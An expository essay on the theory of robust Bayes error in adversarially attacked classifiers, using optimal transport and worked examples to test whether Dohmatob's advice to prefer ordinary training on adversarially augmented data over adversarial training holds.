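# Adversarial training or ordinary training on adversarially augmented data: what the theory of robust Bayes error supports

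## The two training procedures and the advice to prefer one

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. It became a research subject in the 2010s, after researchers found that highly accurate image classifiers could change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the engineer attacks the model throughout training and fits it to the attacked inputs. Elvis Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, instead recommended leaving the training procedure unchanged and changing the data. He based this recommendation on formulas for the smallest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. It is far from obvious that such formulas can rank two training procedures,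 since no training procedure appears in them.

### Errors, attacks and the best possible classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its error is the share of inputs it labels wrongly when they arrive at random from some source, called the data distribution. In practice nobody knows that distribution, so an engineer adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a finite set of labelled examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Ordinary training, which Dohmatob calls "normal training", minimises this average loss without running an attack during fitting.

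*Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, a talk by Dohmatob (2019), shows an attack on a classifier that correctly recognises a photograph of a pig. The attacker adds a faint pattern of noise that changes no pixel value by more than 0.005, and the classifier now returns "airliner". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so a person still sees the same pig. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the limit of 0.005 is the attack budget, written ε.

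The attacker does not find such a pattern by luck. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, uses the model's own gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the loss on the correct label. The attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(h(x), y)))

Here x is the photograph, y is its true label and h is the classifier. The clip operation keeps pixel values within their valid range. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and tiny changes to all of them, each in a well-chosen direction, can add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

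The robust error of a classifier is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by moving them at most ε. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, but it can be much larger. Dohmatob illustrates the gap with a construction from Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in which a classifier averages many features that are each only weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for the first class and −0.03 for the second. A single feature is nearly worthless for telling the classes apart, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. If the attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class, the average also shifts by 0.06. For the first class,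 it moves from around +0.03 to around −0.03, and the classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. Ordinary training favors this classifier because its loss on unaltered data is very low.

The Bayes error is the smallest share of mistakes that any function from inputs to labels can achieve when there is no attacker. Where two classes overlap, the same input sometimes belongs to one and sometimes to the other, so every classifier makes some mistakes. The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any such function can achieve, so no architecture or training method can push a model's robust error below it. It depends only on the data distribution and ε.

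An attacker can make two classes overlap even if they don't overlap in the original data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji et al., 2019) starts from pairs of inputs, one from each class, that lie within 2ε of each other. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε can move both to their midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. If the two classes are equally likely and such pairs make up a tenth of each class, every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%, even one that makes no mistakes on unaltered data.

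### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the quantity that the engineer minimises. With n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model h with parameters θ, and a loss L, the aim is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The bracketed term is the worst loss that an attacker can cause on example i within the budget. The engineer wants the parameters θ that minimize the average of these worst losses. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the worst alteration δᵢ depends on θ. When the parameters change, an alteration that was the most damaging may become harmless, and a different one may become the worst. In each training step, the engineer therefore holds the parameters fixed while computing an attack on every example in a small batch, then updates them to lower the loss on the attacked examples, which are then discarded. The next step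 computes new attacks against the updated model.

Engineers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with the fast gradient sign method or, more often, with several smaller gradient steps. A weak approximation trains the model against an attacker weaker than the real one. Adversarial training also repeats the attacks on every pass through the data. With 50,000 training images, 100 passes and attacks of 10 gradient steps each, the attacks alone need 50 million gradient computations, while attacking every image once before training needs 500,000. If attacks made in advance gave the same robustness, engineers would avoid nearly all of the attack computation and could use any existing training code unchanged.

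### What "adversarially augmented data" can mean

Data augmentation enlarges a dataset with altered copies of its examples, such as mirrored or cropped photographs that keep their labels. Adversarial data augmentation has no single accepted meaning, and Dohmatob's paper formally defines neither it nor adversarial training.

The most literal meaning of "ordinary training on adversarially augmented data" is fixed augmentation. The engineer trains a reference model, attacks it once on every training image, and stores the attacked images with their true labels. The engineer then adds these images to the originals, or replaces the originals with them, and trains the final model on the new dataset in the ordinary way. The final model is never attacked during training. The stored noise was computed to fool the reference model, and the final model may have different weaknesses.

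A second meaning comes from the theory and involves no reference model. An attacker who knows both class distributions moves each of them, within the budget, to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The result is the least favourable pair. As an example in one dimension, suppose the inputs of one class follow a bell curve with mean +1 and those of the other a bell curve with mean −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5. The best classifier for the unaltered data splits the line at 0 and has an error of 15.9%. The attacker does the most harm by shifting the curves towards each other, to means of +0.5 and −0.5. The best classifier for the shifted curves also splits at 0, but its error is 30.9%, which is also the robust Bayes error of the original problem. With enough training data from the shifted curves, ordinary training would produce a classifier that no other can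 beat under attack.

In this one-dimensional example, fixed augmentation can give the same result. If the reference model assigns inputs above some cut-off to the first class, a gradient-sign attack on it moves each input half a unit towards the other class, wherever the cut-off lies. Replacing the originals with the stored attacks therefore reproduces the two shifted curves. There is no reason to expect this with 150,000 pixel values. Two image classifiers can have different gradient directions at the same photograph, and neither set of directions need agree with the least favourable pair, which depends only on the data.

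Many researchers describe adversarial training as a form of data augmentation. The description fits within a single training step, because the engineer produces altered copies of some examples and lowers the ordinary loss on them. Anyone who uses the word this way will find the advice to replace adversarial training with augmentation close to meaningless, or will take it as approval of what they already do. The two procedures differ mainly in whether the engineer recomputes the attacks as the model changes.

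| Procedure | What determines the attacked inputs | When the engineer makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The current state of the model in training | Anew at every step |
| Fixed augmentation | A reference model | Once, before training |
| Ordinary training on the least favourable pair | The two class distributions and ε | Once, before training |

### The advice and its standing

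Dohmatob gave the advice before he wrote the paper. The slides of his talk, dated 2 October 2019, when he worked at Criteo AI Lab, contain a theorem marked as ongoing work. Directly beneath it is the remark that "rather than doing adversarial training, we'd rather do normal training on adversarially augmented data". The theorem relates the limit on robust error to the total variation between the two classes after an attack. Total variation is a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The theorem turns a question about robust classification into one about ordinary classification of data that the attack has moved, and the remark applies the same idea to training.

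The 2020 paper recommends, in its introduction, its conclusion and an appendix, that practitioners do normal training on adversarially augmented data instead of adversarial training on normal data. The recommendation is a by-product. The abstract lists two contributions, the formulas for the robust Bayes error and a set of explicit lower bounds for attacks with a distance budget, and makes no recommendation about training. Dohmatob mainly objected to earlier theory that derived a classifier's vulnerability from its mistakes on unaltered data. He pointed out in the talk that such bounds fail for a classifier that makes no mistakes on that data. He wanted limits that follow from the shape of the two class distributions and hold for every classifier.

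The theorem on the slide suggests that by augmented data he meant data from the least favourable pair. He defines an attack there as a function of an input and its true label, so it does not depend on a model. His example shifts all inputs of one class by one fixed amount and all inputs of the other class by the opposite amount. The algorithm in the paper fits the same reading. It matches as many examples of one class as possible with examples of the other, and the matching determines the attack without using a trained network. A practitioner who reads the advice on its own, though, would most likely take it to mean fixed augmentation, since stored attacks on an existing model are easy to produce and the least favourable pair for a set of photographs is not. The theorem supports fixed augmentation much less, because an attack on one particular model need not be the attack that the theorem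 is about.

Dohmatob posted the first version of the paper on 17 June 2020, four revisions within the next three weeks, and a sixth and last version on 10 November 2020. The preprint's public record lists no journal or conference, though his slides from autumn 2019 tentatively mention AISTATS, a conference on statistics and artificial intelligence, as a possible venue. The lack of a venue matters little for the mathematics, which any reader with the training can check. It matters more for the advice, an informal inference from the mathematics that a referee might have asked him to define more closely or to test.

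Dohmatob's paper contains no experiment that tests this advice by comparing the robust error of a model trained adversarially with that of one trained on augmented data. For the practice, he cites Yang and colleagues (2019), who alter the training set and then fit an ordinary classifier to it. That is a precedent for the general idea, but a single citation cannot establish that the idea works better than adversarial training for the large neural networks on which most practitioners would try it.

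## The smallest possible robust error as a transport problem

The formula behind Dohmatob's advice gives the robust Bayes error in terms of how much of one class an attacker can pair with nearby inputs from the other. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* proves it for two equally likely classes. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends the result to classes of unequal frequency and connects it to game theory.

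Six inputs on a line are enough to follow the derivation. Class A has inputs at 0, 2 and 6, and class B has inputs at 1, 4.5 and 9. All six are equally likely, and the attacker may move any of them by at most ε = 1. Without an attacker, a classifier can get all six right by giving every point on the line the class of the nearest input. Under attack, the same classifier gets only the input at 9 right. For example, the attacker can move the input at 6 to 5, which the classifier labels B because the nearest input is 4.5. The robust error of this classifier is therefore 5/6, and the question is how much lower any classifier's can be.

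### When a classifier is right under attack

A classifier withstands attacks on an input only if it gives the right label at every point the attacker can reach from that input. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* expresses this through a "degraded" version of the classifier, which returns class A at x if the original returns A everywhere within ε of x, returns class B if the original returns B everywhere in that range, and otherwise abstains. The robust error is the share of inputs for which the degraded version does not return the true class.

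If an input x of class A and an input x′ of class B are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, so the degraded version cannot return A at x and B at x′. If the two inputs are more than 2ε apart, no point is within ε of both, and a classifier can be right on both under attack. Let the cost c(x, x′) be 0 for pairs at most 2ε apart and 1 for all other pairs. Every classifier then satisfies

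[right on x] + [right on x′] ≤ 1 + c(x, x′)

where a bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right on that input under attack, and 0 if it is not.

In the six-point example 2ε is 2, and three of the nine distances between the classes are no larger than that:

| | B at 1 | B at 4.5 | B at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | **1** | 4.5 | 9 |
| A at 2 | **1** | 2.5 | 7 |
| A at 6 | 5 | **1.5** | 3 |

### Pairing off the two classes

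Each of these three conflicts forces a mistake on at least one of its two inputs, but a classifier need not make three mistakes. The input at 1 conflicts with both 0 and 2, and a classifier can resolve both conflicts by accepting a mistake on the input at 1. A correct count therefore has to pair inputs so that no input belongs to more than one pair.

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such pairings. Its classic problem is to move piles of earth into holes of the same total volume at the lowest total cost. A plan, called a coupling, specifies how much earth goes from each pile to each hole. For the robust error, the piles are the probability mass of class A and the holes are the probability mass of class B. The cost of moving earth normally increases with distance, but here it is 0 for any distance up to 2ε and 1 for any larger distance.

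Let P be the distribution of inputs in class A and Q the distribution of inputs in class B. The lowest possible average cost is

D = min over couplings of P and Q of Pr[ d(X, X′) > 2ε ]

where d is the distance and (X, X′) is a pair drawn at random from the coupling. D is the share of each class that the attacker cannot pair off with the other class. If ε is 0, only identical inputs pair at no cost, and D equals the total variation between P and Q. D can only fall as ε grows, and it is 0 once the attacker can pair off everything.

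The inequality for single pairs now gives a bound for every classifier. Averaged over the best coupling, its left-hand side becomes the robust accuracy on class A plus the robust accuracy on class B, and its right-hand side becomes 1 + D. The classes are equally likely, so the overall robust accuracy is half the sum of the two accuracies and cannot exceed (1 + D)/2. Therefore

robust error ≥ (1 − D)/2

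This argument assumes only that the classifier gives one label at each point, so it applies equally to a threshold, a neural network and a lookup table.

In the example, the attacker can pair 2 with 1 and 6 with 4.5. That leaves 0 in class A and 9 in class B, which are too far apart to pair. No plan can pair more inputs, because even the class A input nearest to 9 is 3 away. A third of each class is therefore unpaired, so D = 1/3, and every classifier has a robust error of at least (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3.

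### A classifier that reaches the bound

To show that some classifier does as well as (1 − D)/2, one can build it from whatever stops the attacker from pairing off more mass. Take any set U of inputs and write N(U, r) for the set of all points within distance r of U. Class A mass in U can pair at no cost only with class B mass in N(U, 2ε). If there is more of the former than of the latter, the surplus has no partner, so D is at least P(U) − Q(N(U, 2ε)). Strassen proved in 1965 that nothing else stands in the attacker's way:

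D = sup over sets U of [ P(U) − Q(N(U, 2ε)) ]

This is a special case of Kantorovich duality, the theorem that the lowest cost in a transport problem equals the highest value of a corresponding maximisation problem.

Now choose a set U that attains the maximum, and label as A everything within ε of U and as B everything else. Class A inputs in U are safe, since the attacker cannot take them farther than ε from U. Class B inputs more than 2ε from U are also safe, because after a move of length ε they are still more than ε away from it. The robust accuracy is therefore at least ½[P(U) + 1 − Q(N(U, 2ε))], which is (1 + D)/2. If no set attains the maximum exactly, sets that come close to it give classifiers that come equally close. Combined with the lower bound, this gives the formula

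robust Bayes error = (1 − D)/2

For the six points, U can consist of the inputs at 0 and 2. They make up 2/3 of class A, and the only class B input within 2 of them is the one at 1, which is 1/3 of its class. The difference is 1/3, as it should be. The construction labels everything from −1 to 3 as A. A threshold at 3.25, with A below it and B above, gives the same labels at every point that an attacked input can reach. Under attack, it is right on 0, 2, 4.5 and 9 and wrong on 1 and 6, so its robust error is 1/3. It also mislabels 1 and 6 when there is no attack. Replacing the nearest-input classifier with this threshold therefore lowers the robust error from 5/6 to 1/3 but raises the ordinary error from 0 to 1/3.

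For finite datasets with equal weights, the formula is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem about graphs. If we draw a line between every two inputs that conflict, then by the theorem the largest number of lines that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of inputs that together touch every line. The first number is the most separate pairs an attacker can form, and the second is the fewest inputs that a classifier must fail to classify robustly. In the example both are two, since the inputs at 1 and 6 touch all three lines. The inputs at 1 and 4.5 also touch all three, so the best robust classifier need not be unique.

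The robust Bayes error is the largest amount of probability in either class that the attacker can pair off with the other class. When the classes are equally likely, each holds half of the total probability and the attacker can pair off a share 1 − D of that half, so the error is (1 − D)/2. Pydi and Jog proved the corresponding formula for unequal classes, in which the attacker may choose which part of the more common class to use. If class A is three times as common as class B and the attacker can find a partner for all of class B, the robust Bayes error is 1/4, which a classifier achieves by always answering A.

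The robust error may not be well defined, because the set of all points within ε of a well-behaved region can be too irregular for the standard definition of probability. Pydi and Jog point out that some earlier work contained faulty proofs because it ignored this problem. They repair the definition and prove that a best classifier exists when inputs are lists of real numbers. For more general spaces, they prove only that there are classifiers whose robust error is as close to the minimum as desired. This doesn't affect image data in practice, but it means that the formula holds for arbitrary classifiers on real-valued inputs, not only those with smooth boundaries.

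### From paired inputs to moved data

The link to augmented data comes from a second way of writing D. Suppose the attacker moves the whole of class A to a new distribution P′ and the whole of class B to a new distribution Q′, taking no probability mass farther than ε. In technical terms, P′ is within ε of P in ∞-Wasserstein distance, and likewise for Q′ and Q. Then

D = min over all such P′ and Q′ of TV(P′, Q′)

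where TV is the total variation. The pair that attains the minimum is the least favourable pair. Pydi and Jog proved this equality and credit Dohmatob with a similar result. Dohmatob gave his version the title "Adversarially augmented data, a proxy for adversarial robustness", and it is the part of his paper that comes closest to the advice on training.

The proof has two halves. The first starts with any permitted P′ and Q′. By the definition of total variation, we can pair the mass of P′ with that of Q′ so that a share 1 − TV(P′, Q′) sits at the same point as its partner. Both partners moved at most ε to reach that point, so their original positions are at most 2ε apart. Pairing the original positions therefore gives a coupling of P and Q in which at most a share TV(P′, Q′) of the pairs is more than 2ε apart. D is the smallest such share over all couplings, so it cannot exceed TV(P′, Q′).

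For the second half, we start from the best coupling of P and Q. We move each pair of partners at most 2ε apart to their midpoint and leave all other mass where it is, so nothing moves farther than ε. The moved classes now coincide except for the share D whose partners were more than 2ε away, so their total variation is at most D. It also cannot be less than D, so it equals D.

In the six-point example, the attacker moves 2 and 1 to 1.5 and moves 6 and 4.5 to 5.25. Class A is then at 0, 1.5 and 5.25, and class B is at 1.5, 5.25 and 9. Two thirds of each class now coincides with the other, so the total variation is 1/3 and the ordinary Bayes error of the moved data is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. This ordinary classification problem has the same minimum error as the original problem under attack. The attacker could have paired 1 with 0 instead of 2, so the least favourable pair need not be unique either.

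The second half of the proof requires midpoints, which exist for lists of real numbers under all the usual distances but not in every space. In the "discrete" metric, for example, any two different inputs are at distance 1. With ε = 0.5, every pair is within 2ε, so D is 0 and the formula (1 − D)/2 gives a robust Bayes error of 50%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot move any input, so the true value is 0 if the classes do not overlap. The more general cost function in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* avoids this problem because it depends directly on whether the attacker can bring two inputs to a common point.

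The argument works as long as any two inputs at most 2ε apart have some point within ε of both, even if that point isn't an exact midpoint. For example, an image file has no brightness value halfway between 3 and 4, but if the attacker may change each pixel by up to a whole number of steps, such an image always exists.

### Whether the attacker or the classifier moves first

In the formula, the attacker moves the data and then someone finds the best classifier for the moved data. Real attacks happen in the opposite order, because the engineer releases a classifier and the attacker responds to it. Let err(h; P′, Q′) be the ordinary error of classifier h on the moved classes. The formula for D implies

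max over (P′, Q′) of [ min over h of err(h; P′, Q′) ] = min over h of [ max over (P′, Q′) of err(h; P′, Q′) ]

On the left, the attacker commits first and the classifier adapts; on the right, the order is reversed. The left-hand side can never be larger, because whoever moves second knows the other's choice. In many games it is strictly smaller, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the player who moves second always wins.

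Pydi and Jog obtain the equality by computing both sides. The right-hand side is the robust Bayes error, because against a fixed classifier the attacker can do equally well by moving inputs one by one or by moving the two distributions. By the transport formula, it equals (1 − D)/2. On the left-hand side, the best classifier for a given P′ and Q′ has error (1 − TV(P′, Q′))/2. The attacker maximizes this error by minimizing the total variation, whose smallest value is D, so the left-hand side is also (1 − D)/2.

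Standard minimax theorems would not have given this result. They usually assume that a player can blend two strategies into a third, and a blend of two classifiers that answer only A or B is not itself such a classifier. For real-valued inputs, Pydi and Jog also give a different proof that uses the work of Huber and Strassen (1973) on statistical tests with contaminated data. Huber and Strassen's theorem applies if the function v(S) = P(N(S, ε)), the probability that an attacker can bring a class A input into the set S, satisfies

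v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T)

It does, because a point within ε of S ∪ T is within ε of S or of T, and a point within ε of S ∩ T is within ε of both. This second proof shows that, for real-valued inputs, a least favourable pair and a best robust classifier exist, whether or not the classes are equally common.

The equality gives a way to check that an answer is optimal. If a classifier has a robust error of 1/3, and the best ordinary error on some permitted pair of moved classes is also 1/3, then no classifier has a lower robust error and no permitted move forces a higher ordinary error. This shows that the threshold at 3.25 and the moved classes above are both optimal. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* uses the same method for bell curves. In the earlier example with means of +1 and −1 and ε = 0.5, a threshold at 0 has a robust error of Φ(−0.5) = 0.309,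 where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The best ordinary error on the shifted curves is also 0.309, so no classifier has a lower robust error.

The same method works with many independent features of unit variance. Let feature i have mean +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, and let the attacker shift every feature by up to ε. The best attack brings each pair of means closer together by ε on either side, or makes them equal if |μᵢ| is smaller than ε. The robust Bayes error is Φ(−α), with

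α = √( Σᵢ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² )

For the earlier example of 10,000 features with means of +0.03 and −0.03, α is 3 without an attacker. A budget of 0.01 raises the robust Bayes error from 0.1% to 2.3%, and a budget of 0.02 raises it to 15.9%. At budgets of 0.03 or more, the error is 50%, because the attacker can make the two classes identical. At the example's budget of 0.06, the averaging classifier does far worse than guessing, but no classifier could do better than guessing.

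The equality depends on how the attacker is constrained. Pydi and Jog contrast it with a result of Pinot and colleagues (2020), who proved that no pair of fixed strategies is in equilibrium when the attacker is penalised for moving inputs instead of facing a fixed limit. The equality also concerns the count of errors, whereas engineers minimise a surrogate loss such as the logistic loss. Pydi and Jog suggest only that identifying worst-case distributions could lead to new robust algorithms, and do not recommend a training procedure. They are much more cautious than Dohmatob is in his advice.

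### The factor of two in Dohmatob's version

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* uses the same kind of transport cost but sets the limit at ε instead of 2ε. Dohmatob defines an attack by which points the attacker may substitute for each input, and treats two inputs of different classes as conflicting if the attacker may replace one directly with the other. When the attacker can move an input by at most ε, this means the two inputs are at most ε apart. But inputs up to 2ε apart also conflict, because the attacker can move both to the same point between them.

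His lower bound is still valid. A stricter limit gives fewer pairs zero cost, so the transport cost can only rise and (1 − cost)/2 can only fall. The result therefore cannot exceed the true robust Bayes error, and it equals the robust Bayes error for an attacker with half the budget.

| Example | Error without an attacker | Bound with limit ε | Exact value with limit 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves at +1 and −1, ε = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.309 |
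| Six points, ε = 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

For the bell curves, the limit ε corresponds to shifting the means only to +0.75 and −0.75, and Φ(−0.75) is 0.227. For the six points, the attacker can no longer match 6 with 4.5, which are 1.5 apart, so only one pair can be matched instead of two.

Dohmatob also writes that his inequality becomes an equality for distance-based attacks in spaces with midpoints. Both rows of the table show that this is incorrect under his definitions, but it becomes correct if 2ε replaces ε. Despite this mistake, his later lower bounds hold, though they are weaker than they could have been.

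It matters more for anyone who wants to use the theorem to generate training data. In Dohmatob's version, the attacker moves each class by at most ε/2, so the augmented data come from an attacker with half the real budget. This does no harm for the two bell curves, since the best threshold is 0 at every budget below 1, but it does for the six points. With moves of at most 0.5, the attacker can bring 2 and 1 together at 1.5 but has to leave 6 and 4.5 apart. A classifier that answers A below 3.25, B from there to 5.25, A from there to 7.5 and B above that makes only one mistake on the resulting data, which is the best possible. Against the real attacker, with ε = 1, it fails on 1, 4.5 and 6, so its robust error is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the simple threshold at 3.25.

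### Attacks that cannot split a point mass

The attacker in the formula may send identical inputs to different places. If a third of class A sits at a single point, the attacker can move half of that mass left and half right. Pydi and Jog (2019) proved that attackers who choose each input's destination at random, within the budget, do exactly as much damage to any given classifier as attackers who move whole distributions by at most ε. An attacker limited to one destination for each combination of input and label has fewer options.

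Dohmatob shows that fixed rules do as well as random ones if both classes have densities, which means that their probability is spread out rather than concentrated on single points. He also gives an example with concentrated probability in which fixed rules do worse. If we rescale it so that the attacker can move inputs by up to ε = 1, class A has a third of its probability at each of −2, 0 and 2, and class B has half at each of −2 and 2.

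An attacker who may split mass can make the two classes identical. The attacker moves half of the class A mass at 0 to −1 and the other half to +1. For class B, the attacker moves a third of the mass at each of its two points one unit towards the centre and leaves the rest in place. Both classes then have 1/3 of their mass at −2, 1/6 at −1, 1/6 at +1 and 1/3 at +2. The total variation between them is 0, so the robust Bayes error is 50%.

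With a fixed rule, each point's mass has to stay together. Class B then consists of two lumps of 1/2, which can never meet, and class A consists of three lumps of 1/3. The attacker does best by putting two class A lumps on one class B lump and the third on the other. Class A then has masses of 2/3 and 1/3 where class B has 1/2 and 1/2, so the total variation is 1/6. Dohmatob gives the value as 2/6 because his proof measures total variation on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. On data moved by this fixed rule, the best classifier has an error of (1 − 1/6)/2, or about 41.7%.

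Every classifier in this example has a robust error of at least 50%, even against attackers who follow fixed rules. Once a classifier is chosen, the attacker needs only one destination that it labels wrongly for each vulnerable input, and Pydi and Jog proved that a fixed rule then does as much damage as any random one. The gap between 41.7% and 50% arises because no single fixed rule can force every classifier to an error of at least 50%. The minimax equality therefore fails if the attacker has to commit first and may not split mass.

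When both classes contain the same number of equally weighted examples, as the six points do, the attacker has a best pairing that splits no example. If the classes differ in size and the engineer reweights them to be equally likely, the best pairing may have to split some examples, as it does here. An engineer who stores one attacked copy of each example is using a fixed rule, which cannot split an example, so the stored data can be easier to classify than the least favourable pair. Storing several copies of an example, each with its own destination and weight, removes this particular obstacle.

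## From the formula to the advice, premise by premise

Dohmatob passes from the formula to the advice in one sentence. He writes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that his formulas "suggest" ordinary training on adversarially augmented data, and he calls the principle "a natural consequence" of them. He does not set out the steps in between. If "augmented data" means data from the least favourable pair, which is the reading that fits his theorem best, the argument needs four premises:

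1. The robust Bayes error equals the ordinary Bayes error on the least favourable pair.
2. Ordinary training on data from that pair produces a classifier whose error on the pair is close to this Bayes error.
3. Such a classifier also has close to the lowest possible robust error on the original data.
4. An engineer can produce the least favourable pair.

If all four premises hold, ordinary training on augmented data gives a classifier that is nearly as robust as any classifier can be. The advice to prefer this procedure to adversarial training would still need a claim about how well adversarial training does.

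### The first two premises

Premise 1 is a theorem for two classes, a fixed budget and inputs that are lists of real numbers. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves a version that, unlike the corresponding theorem of Pydi and Jog, does not assume that both classes have densities. This version therefore also covers finite datasets, where all the probability is concentrated on individual points.

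Premise 2 is the usual expectation of statistical learning. It holds if the model is flexible enough to come close to the best classifier for the moved data, the fitting procedure finds a good solution, and there are enough examples. The number of examples needed can be large. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* derives the lowest loss any learning rule can reach under attack when the classes are bell curves in d dimensions with unknown means. In a low-noise version of this problem, which Schmidt and colleagues had studied, a robust classifier needs at most a constant times ε²d examples and at least a constant times ε²d/log d. This limit applies to every learning rule, including adversarial training. It also applies to ordinary training on moved examples, because moving an example adds no information about the class it came from. A shortage of data therefore gives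 no reason to prefer either procedure.

### A best classifier for the moved data that is not robust

Premise 3 is false, as the six-point example shows. The original inputs are 0, 2 and 6 for class A and 1, 4.5 and 9 for class B. The attacker moves class A to 0, 1.5 and 5.25 and class B to 1.5, 5.25 and 9. There is now one example from each class at 1.5 and at 5.25, so every classifier gets at least two of the six examples wrong, and the lowest possible error on the moved data is 1/3.

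Suppose that training produces a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point on the line the label of the closest moved example. The rule has to break the two ties somehow, and there are four ways to do it:

| Label at 1.5 | Label at 5.25 | Resulting rule | Error on the moved data | Robust error on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A below 7.125, B above | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A | B | A below 3.375, B above | 1/3 | 1/3 |
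| B | A | A below 0.75, B to 3.375, A to 7.125, B above | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | B | A below 0.75, B above | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All four rules are optimal on the moved data, but two of them have twice the lowest possible robust error. One of these two assigns B at 1.5 and A at 5.25. The attacker moves the class A input at 0 to 1, where the rule assigns B, and moves the class B input at 1 to 0, where it assigns A. The rule misclassifies the inputs at 2 and 4.5 even without a move. Only the inputs at 6 and 9 are safe from the attacker, because the rule assigns the right label everywhere within 1 of them.

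The tie at 5.25 is harmless, but the tie at 1.5 is not, because the input at 1 conflicts with both 0 and 2. A robustly optimal classifier has to accept an error on the input at 1 and answer A everywhere within reach of 2, including at 1.5. The moved data contain only one of these conflicts, because the input at 1 has been moved to the same point as the input at 2 and can't also be moved toward 0. At 1.5 the data contain one example of each class, which gives no reason to prefer A.

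Restricting the model to very simple classifiers does not help. If the model can only use a threshold, with A below and B above, every threshold between 0 and 9 has an error of 1/3 on the moved data, except at the exact points where examples sit, so ordinary training error gives no basis for choosing among them. Under attack on the original data, the robust error is 1/3 only for thresholds between 3 and 3.5 or between 7 and 8, which make up a sixth of the range. It is 2/3 for thresholds below 1 and 1/2 for the rest.

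Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives the general condition that these classifiers violate. Take a classifier h and a pair of moved classes that the attacker can reach within the budget. Then h is robustly optimal and the pair is least favourable if and only if two things are true:

- For each class, the share of original inputs on which an attacker can make h fail equals the share of moved inputs that h gets wrong.
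- No classifier has a lower ordinary error on the pair than h.

Ordinary training on the pair works towards only the second condition. The first requires the moved data to be a worst-case attack on this classifier, so it depends on the labels that h gives at every point within ε of an original input, including points with no moved example. Both conditions hold for the threshold at 3.25, which fails on a third of each class under attack and mislabels a third of each moved class. For the rule in the third row of the table, an attacker can cause failures on two thirds of each class, but the rule mislabels only one third of the moved data. The engineer can't see this difference in the training error, and the natural way to look for it is to attack the finished classifier.

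*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves the same pair of conditions for surrogate losses, so the first condition is still needed when a smooth loss replaces the count of errors.

### The reply from equilibrium

A defender of the advice can answer that, as Pydi and Jog proved for real-valued inputs, a least favourable pair and a robustly optimal classifier h* form an equilibrium. This makes h* a best ordinary classifier for the pair as well. If V is the robust Bayes error, the reason fits on one line:

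V = robust error of h* ≥ error of h* on the pair ≥ lowest error of any classifier on the pair = V

The first inequality holds because the pair is one of the attacks h* has to withstand. Both ends of the chain equal V, so every term between them does too. The argument works for every robustly optimal classifier and every least favourable pair, so training on such a pair never rules out the classifiers that would be best under attack.

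But the advice depends on the converse, that every best classifier for the pair is robust, or at least that the one training finds is. The line above shows only that the robustly optimal classifiers are among the best ordinary ones, and in the six-point example they are a minority of the thresholds. Training methods do tend to find some equally good fits rather than others, and some of these tendencies may favour robust classifiers. That would have to be established by studying the training method, because the formula has no term for it.

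The choice of least favourable pair also matters, even though V is the same for all of them. Suppose the attacker in the six-point example splits the class B input at 1, sending half its weight to 0.5 and half to 1.5. The class A inputs at 0 and 2 move to the same two points, each with its full weight, and the inputs at 6 and 4.5 still meet at 5.25. The lowest error on these data is again 1/3, so this is another least favourable pair. Class A now has twice as much weight as class B at both 0.5 and 1.5, so every optimal classifier labels both points A. This removes a harmful tie, and a nearest-neighbour rule trained on this pair has a robust error of 1/3 however it breaks the remaining tie at 5.25. But the pair doesn't determine the labels between its data points, so a threshold at 2 is still optimal on the data. Its robust error is still 1/2, because the attacker can push the class A input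 at 2 past it.

### Without ties

For classes with densities, Frank proves that the best robust classifier is unique "up to degeneracy" exactly when some least favourable pair has no ties, except on a set of probability zero. "Up to degeneracy" means that two robustly optimal classifiers may differ only in a region where any relabelling leaves the robust error unchanged. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same equivalence to study adversarial training with surrogate losses.

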